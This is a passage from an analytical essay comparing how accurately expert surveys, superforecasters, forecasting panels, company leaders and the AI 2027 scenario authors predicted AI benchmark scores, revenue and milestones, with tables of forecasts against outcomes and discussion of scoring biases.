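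## Whose forecasts have been closer so far?

Nobody can yet score a forecast that puts AGI in 2033 or 2050. But the same groups have also forecast nearer events, such as the best score on a mathematics test or an AI company's revenue, and some of the outcomes are now known. Here, a forecast is "too slow" if AI progressed faster than expected, and "too fast" if it progressed more slowly.

Alexander's *Through a Glass Darkly* graded ESPAI's older milestones in 2023, and Epoch AI scored the AI Digest panel. Most of the newer outcomes come from the Forecasting Research Institute and Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). FrontierMath contains very hard mathematics problems, LiveCodeBench Pro contains competition programming problems, and SWE-bench Verified contains real software faults. METR's 80% time horizon is the length of task that a model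 completes 80% of the time.

| Event | Group | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI writes a good high-school history essay | ESPAI 2016 | 2023 | 2023 |
| The same | ESPAI 2022 | 2025 | 2023 |
| AI beats the best Angry Birds players | ESPAI 2016 | 2020 | Not by 2023 |
| AI solves a major open mathematics problem | ESPAI 2024 | About 2054 | Claimed in September 2026, not yet verified |
| FrontierMath, end of 2025 | AI Digest panel | 40% | 40.7% |
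| SWE-bench Verified, end of 2025 | AI Digest panel | 88% | 80.9% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, end of 2025 | AI Digest panel | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| FrontierMath, end of 2026 | Todd, on the LEAP panel (most panellists expected less) | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), end of 2026 | LEAP experts | 14% | At least 33% within weeks of the survey |
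| METR's 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | LEAP experts / superforecasters / public | 3.4 / 3.5 / 3 hours | 3.1 hours by May 2026 |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | Superforecasters | $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Yearly revenue rate of the largest AI company, September 2026 | *AI 2027* scenario | $38 billion | About $65 billion |

All the group forecasts are medians except the last, which comes from a scenario.

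### ESPAI's milestones

Respondents in the 2016 round forecast when AI would reach 32 milestones. By 2023, six had come earlier than the median forecast and six were late, so Alexander found no bias in either direction. The 2022 round repeated the list, and nine milestones came early and none late. Respondents had given each of eight of those nine less than a 10% chance of arriving as early as it did.

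The 2022 result makes the forecasts look worse than they were. The earliest median was 2024, so no milestone could have been late when Alexander graded the list in 2023. At least three of the nine milestones had been reached before anyone answered the survey. For example, respondents gave 2027 as the year AI would play poker well enough to win the World Series of Poker, but a program had already beaten a champion in 2019. Another five, which respondents had put four to ten years away, arrived together with ChatGPT three months after the survey closed, so they are closer to one surprise than to five separate ones.

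Still, experts who keep up with their field shouldn't predict that a task AI can already do is five years away. Alexander suspects that many respondents pick a number of years that sounds reasonable, whatever year they are asked. Between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, the predicted date for the median milestone moved three years later, about half the six-year shift expected if respondents always gave the same number of years. Grace and colleagues found the same drift in a smaller set, where 15 of 18 milestones from 2016 had later dates in the newer surveys. If respondents do choose dates this way, the 2016 forecasts may have been accurate partly by luck.

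The late milestones are also hard to interpret. ESPAI counts a task as feasible once a top laboratory could do it within a year if it chose to, so Angry Birds may have been feasible for years without any laboratory being interested enough to demonstrate it.

### The mathematics forecast

The forecast that may prove furthest off is for solving a long-standing open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. VentureBeat's *Survey says there’s a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks* reports that respondents in the 2023 ESPAI round put this 27 years away, in about 2050. A year later the median was about 2054, while the HLMI date had moved five years earlier, to about 2042.

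In September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium Prize question about the equations that describe flowing fluids. Todd thinks the solution is probably right, but nobody has formally validated it, and he says that could take several years. If it holds up, the researchers' median forecast, given less than two years earlier, was about 28 years too late. Todd adds that by October AI had solved hundreds of other open problems, some of which might be important enough to meet the milestone even if mathematicians find a fatal gap in the Navier–Stokes solution.

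Forecasters with earlier AGI dates did not expect this either. Todd, who had argued in March 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a real possibility, gave a 7% chance of a Millennium solution by the end of 2027. Murphy and colleagues report that LEAP's median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help solve such a problem by 2040. That is much closer than 2054, but the forecast also covers substantial help, which is easier than a full solution.

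### The 2022 Persuasion Tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament offers a cleaner comparison because experts and superforecasters answered the same questions in the same months. In 2022, its 169 participants forecast nuclear, biological, climate and AI risks, along with nearer events that could test their accuracy. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scored forecasts on the 38 of 172 questions that had known outcomes.

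Four of the outcomes concerned AI. Three were scores on MATH (competition problems), MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts). The fourth was a gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems achieved in July 2025. The table gives the probability each group had assigned to what happened.

| Outcome | AI experts | Superforecasters | Experts' probability divided by superforecasters' |
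|---|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
| MMLU score | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY score | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |

Both groups were too slow on all four, and superforecasters were slower. If the four outcomes were independent, we could multiply the ratios to see how strongly they favour the experts:

2.3 × 3.5 × 2.2 × 3.7 ≈ 65.

But the outcomes weren't independent, since rapid improvement in large language models caused all of them. If we count them as a single outcome that provides average evidence, the odds favour the experts by only the fourth root of 65, or about 2.8 to 1. The right figure is somewhere between 2.8 to 1 and 65 to 1.

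Across all 38 questions the two groups were almost equally accurate, because experts did worse on other questions. Climate experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. The experts also expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year and superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the actual amount was 0.01 million.

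Experts in AI and climate technology both expected faster progress in their fields than superforecasters did, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate technology. Self-selection would produce this pattern, so the AI experts' better scores may be partly due to their having chosen a field that then sped up.

### LEAP and Todd's ranking

LEAP's median expert expected a score of 14% on the hard part of LiveCodeBench Pro by the end of 2026, but GPT-5.2 soon scored more than twice that. The set had only 15 problems, so the forecast amounted to about two correct answers, and GPT-5.2 got five. A reader commented under the Forecasting Research Institute's report that the four leading models had previously solved one problem each, three different ones in total, so the number solved by at least one model had risen by only two.

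Todd gives a different figure for LiveCodeBench Pro, 53% by the end of 2025, and doesn't explain the difference. He may have used another model's result on a set of the same size, since 53% is eight problems out of 15. With only 15 problems, a score of 33% has a standard error of about 12 percentage points, so neither number is precise, but both are well above 14%.

The time-horizon question shows how quickly a forecast can become outdated. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the record more than doubled on 8 May 2026, three days before LEAP's survey closed, when METR added Claude Mythos Preview at 3 hours and 6 minutes. Anthropic's staff had been using that model since February, so they could have guessed the answer before most panellists had a measurement. This is good evidence that access helps with forecasts a few months ahead, though the advantage disappeared within weeks.

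Todd compared each group's forecasts with about 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the public underestimated its pace the most, while AI experts underestimated it by less. Company leaders slightly overestimated it. What they expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months.

Todd isn't a neutral judge, because he sits on the LEAP panel, has argued for early AGI, and scored his own forecasts as well as other people's. He reports, though, that his own two clear misses also predicted progress that was too slow, and he acknowledges that most forecasters were right to expect little effect on economic output and employment by now. His ordering of the groups doesn't hold on every question, since LEAP's superforecasters forecast a slightly longer time horizon than its experts did.

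### The record of people with early dates

The AI Digest panel did well on benchmarks for 2025. Its forecasts were almost exactly right on FrontierMath and on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems. It overestimated progress on SWE-bench Verified and underestimated it on Cybench, a set of hacking tasks, where it expected 62% and the best model reached 82%. It also overestimated how many Americans would name technology as the country's most important problem. The median forecast was 2%, and the actual figure was about 0.6%.

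The accuracy of the panel's 40% forecast for FrontierMath depended heavily on when people answered. OpenAI's o3 model scored 24% at the end of 2024, while the survey was open. According to *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far*, that score was already above the median forecast for the end of 2025 from people who answered before they knew about o3. The 40% forecast must have come largely from people who answered afterwards.

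Epoch AI also split the panel by AGI date. People who expected HLMI by 2030 gave higher benchmark forecasts than people who expected it later, but the two groups were about equally accurate. The later group did slightly better, though the difference could easily be due to chance. On this evidence, we can't judge whose AGI date is better by how well they predict next year's benchmark results.

Company leaders have a worse record when scored against their own deadlines. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five prominent predictions by September 2026, marking four wrong and one, the Olympiad gold medal, right. Three of the wrong predictions came from company leaders. Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, had expected AI to write 90% of code by 2025, OpenAI's Sam Altman had expected AI agents to join the workforce that year, and Elon Musk had predicted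 AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The fourth was the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's old prediction that radiologists would become obsolete.

This is a tiny sample, and the site picks the most publicized predictions, which are probably bolder than most. Pass-or-fail grading also treats a prediction that comes true two months late the same as one that never does, so Todd can say the leaders expected progress slightly too soon while the site marks their predictions wrong. But Musk's prediction is the closest thing to an AGI date that anyone has been able to score, and it was too early.

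Todd's rule of thumb allows a rough adjustment. In early 2026, some company leaders expected AGI within one to four years. If it takes up to three times as long as they forecast, the range becomes 2027 to 2038, which is still earlier than ESPAI's 2042. However, errors in forecasts over months may be a poor guide to errors over years, because the hardest problems could come last.

Progress has also been slower than the scenario *AI 2027* predicted on most measures. Kokotajlo, Alexander (who also graded ESPAI's milestones) and colleagues (2025) treated 2027 as the most likely year for AGI, but their median forecasts were somewhat later, so a delay of a year or two wouldn't refute them. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who both co-wrote the scenario, estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that progress in 2025 was about 65% of the predicted pace. By July 2026 they had raised this estimate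 to about 75%.

In the scenario, published in April 2025, AI takes over AI research during 2027, 21 to 33 months after publication. Dividing that wait by a pace converts the pace into a date.

| Actual pace | Months from April 2025 | When the takeover starts and ends |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 21 to 33 | Start of 2027 to end of 2027 |
| 75% | 28 to 44 | Summer 2027 to end of 2028 |
| 65% | 32 to 51 | End of 2027 to mid-2029 |

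The estimated pace of progress depends on how the predictions are averaged. Lifland and Kokotajlo got 65% of the scenario's pace when they gave each category of prediction a similar weight. Across individual predictions, the mean was 75% and the median was 84%. Revenue ran slightly ahead of the scenario in 2025, but the best SWE-bench Verified score in mid-2025 was 74.5%, well below the scenario's 85%.

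In November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, mostly because of AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that this would put AI's contribution five months ahead of the scenario. Less than three months earlier, they had given such a speed-up less than a 4% chance even in their most aggressive forecast. If METR is right, forecasters known for early dates also underestimated the pace of progress.

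That would be a striking result, but it rests on an estimate with a wide range: METR wouldn't be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic to produce the estimate, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), and Anthropic then redacted the most important evidence as proprietary. Outsiders can't check the estimate the way they can check a benchmark score.

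Metaculus users moved their date for AGI earlier between 2023 and 2025, then later, from 2031 to about 2033 by early 2026. The 2031 and 2033 figures come from different papers, which may not have used the same question. The later date means that users came to see their 2025 forecast as too early, though that forecast hasn't been scored against an outcome. Alexander cites an analysis of questions with known answers, in which Metaculus beat a simple formula based on past frequencies by 0.88 points on 56 AI questions, compared with 1.25 points on all 1,373 questions.

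### Why early scoring makes forecasters look slow

Several of the misses in the table come from forecasts for the end of 2026 that people scored before that date. Scoring early biases the count toward forecasts that were too low. A forecast is certainly too low once a record score or a company's revenue passes it, which can happen months before the deadline, but a forecast that is too high can't fail until the deadline.

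Counting misses before the deadline can make an unbiased panel look too slow. Suppose a panel makes ten forecasts for December, of which five will turn out too low and five too high. By September, events may have overtaken three of the low ones, so the count would be three too slow and none too fast. Todd's own forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading companies by the end of 2026 may prove too high, but it wasn't yet a miss when he wrote in October.

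The tilt doesn't explain everything, because FrontierMath reached 94% when Todd had expected 32%, and no later result can make that forecast accurate. Forecasts whose deadlines have passed are fairer evidence, and their results are mixed. The Persuasion Tournament's AI forecasts were all too slow, while the AI Digest panel's were too fast on some questions and too slow on others.

### What the scores imply about the four explanations

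Better information is the best-supported explanation for why some forecasts were closer. AI experts gave the tournament's AI outcomes about two and a half times the probability that superforecasters did, and Anthropic's staff had a head start on the time-horizon question. But most of the useful information was public, and following the field closely seems to have mattered more than having private information. ESPAI's respondents could have read about the poker program, and the AI Digest panel did well without any special access.

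Self-selection also remains a plausible explanation because of the climate results. AI has advanced quickly since 2022, so we can't tell from scores on AI questions alone whether accurate forecasters knew more or just tended to expect fast progress.

Professional caution is a doubtful explanation for why the forecasts of ESPAI's respondents have been too late since 2022. Superforecasters and members of the public made the same mistake, though they have no scientific reputation in AI to protect. Errors in the 2016 round were also split evenly between too early and too late, which is hard to reconcile with a permanent habit of caution.

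The scores don't test the last explanation, differences between questions. Even if AI solved every problem in FrontierMath, that wouldn't show whether researchers really meant their date for every task or their much later date for every occupation.

### From benchmark scores to AGI dates

A forecaster who expected slower progress on benchmarks should probably move their AGI date earlier, but the benchmarks don't show how far. Suppose that at the end of 2024 a researcher put HLMI 17 years away, allowing six years for AI to master hard mathematics and programming and another 11 for everything else, such as physical work and learning on the job, but the first part takes only two years. If the researcher still allows 11 years for the rest, the date moves from 2042 to about 2038. If they decide the rest will also go three times as fast as they expected, it moves to around 2030, the AI Digest panel's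 date.

The two parts may also overlap or affect each other, since AI that is good at programming could speed up work on the rest. Lifland and Erdil disagree about roughly this. Epoch AI describes their dispute as being about how much benchmarks show about how far away AGI is, so they could predict the same benchmark scores for next year and still give AGI dates decades apart.

The tournament's participants forecast one event that comes close to AGI itself, which is the philosopher Nick Bostrom affirming by 2030 that AGI exists. Experts gave this a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%. If he does affirm it, the result will favour the experts by nine to one, but if he doesn't, it will favour the superforecasters by only 99 to 91. Four more years without AGI would therefore do little to show which group forecast better.
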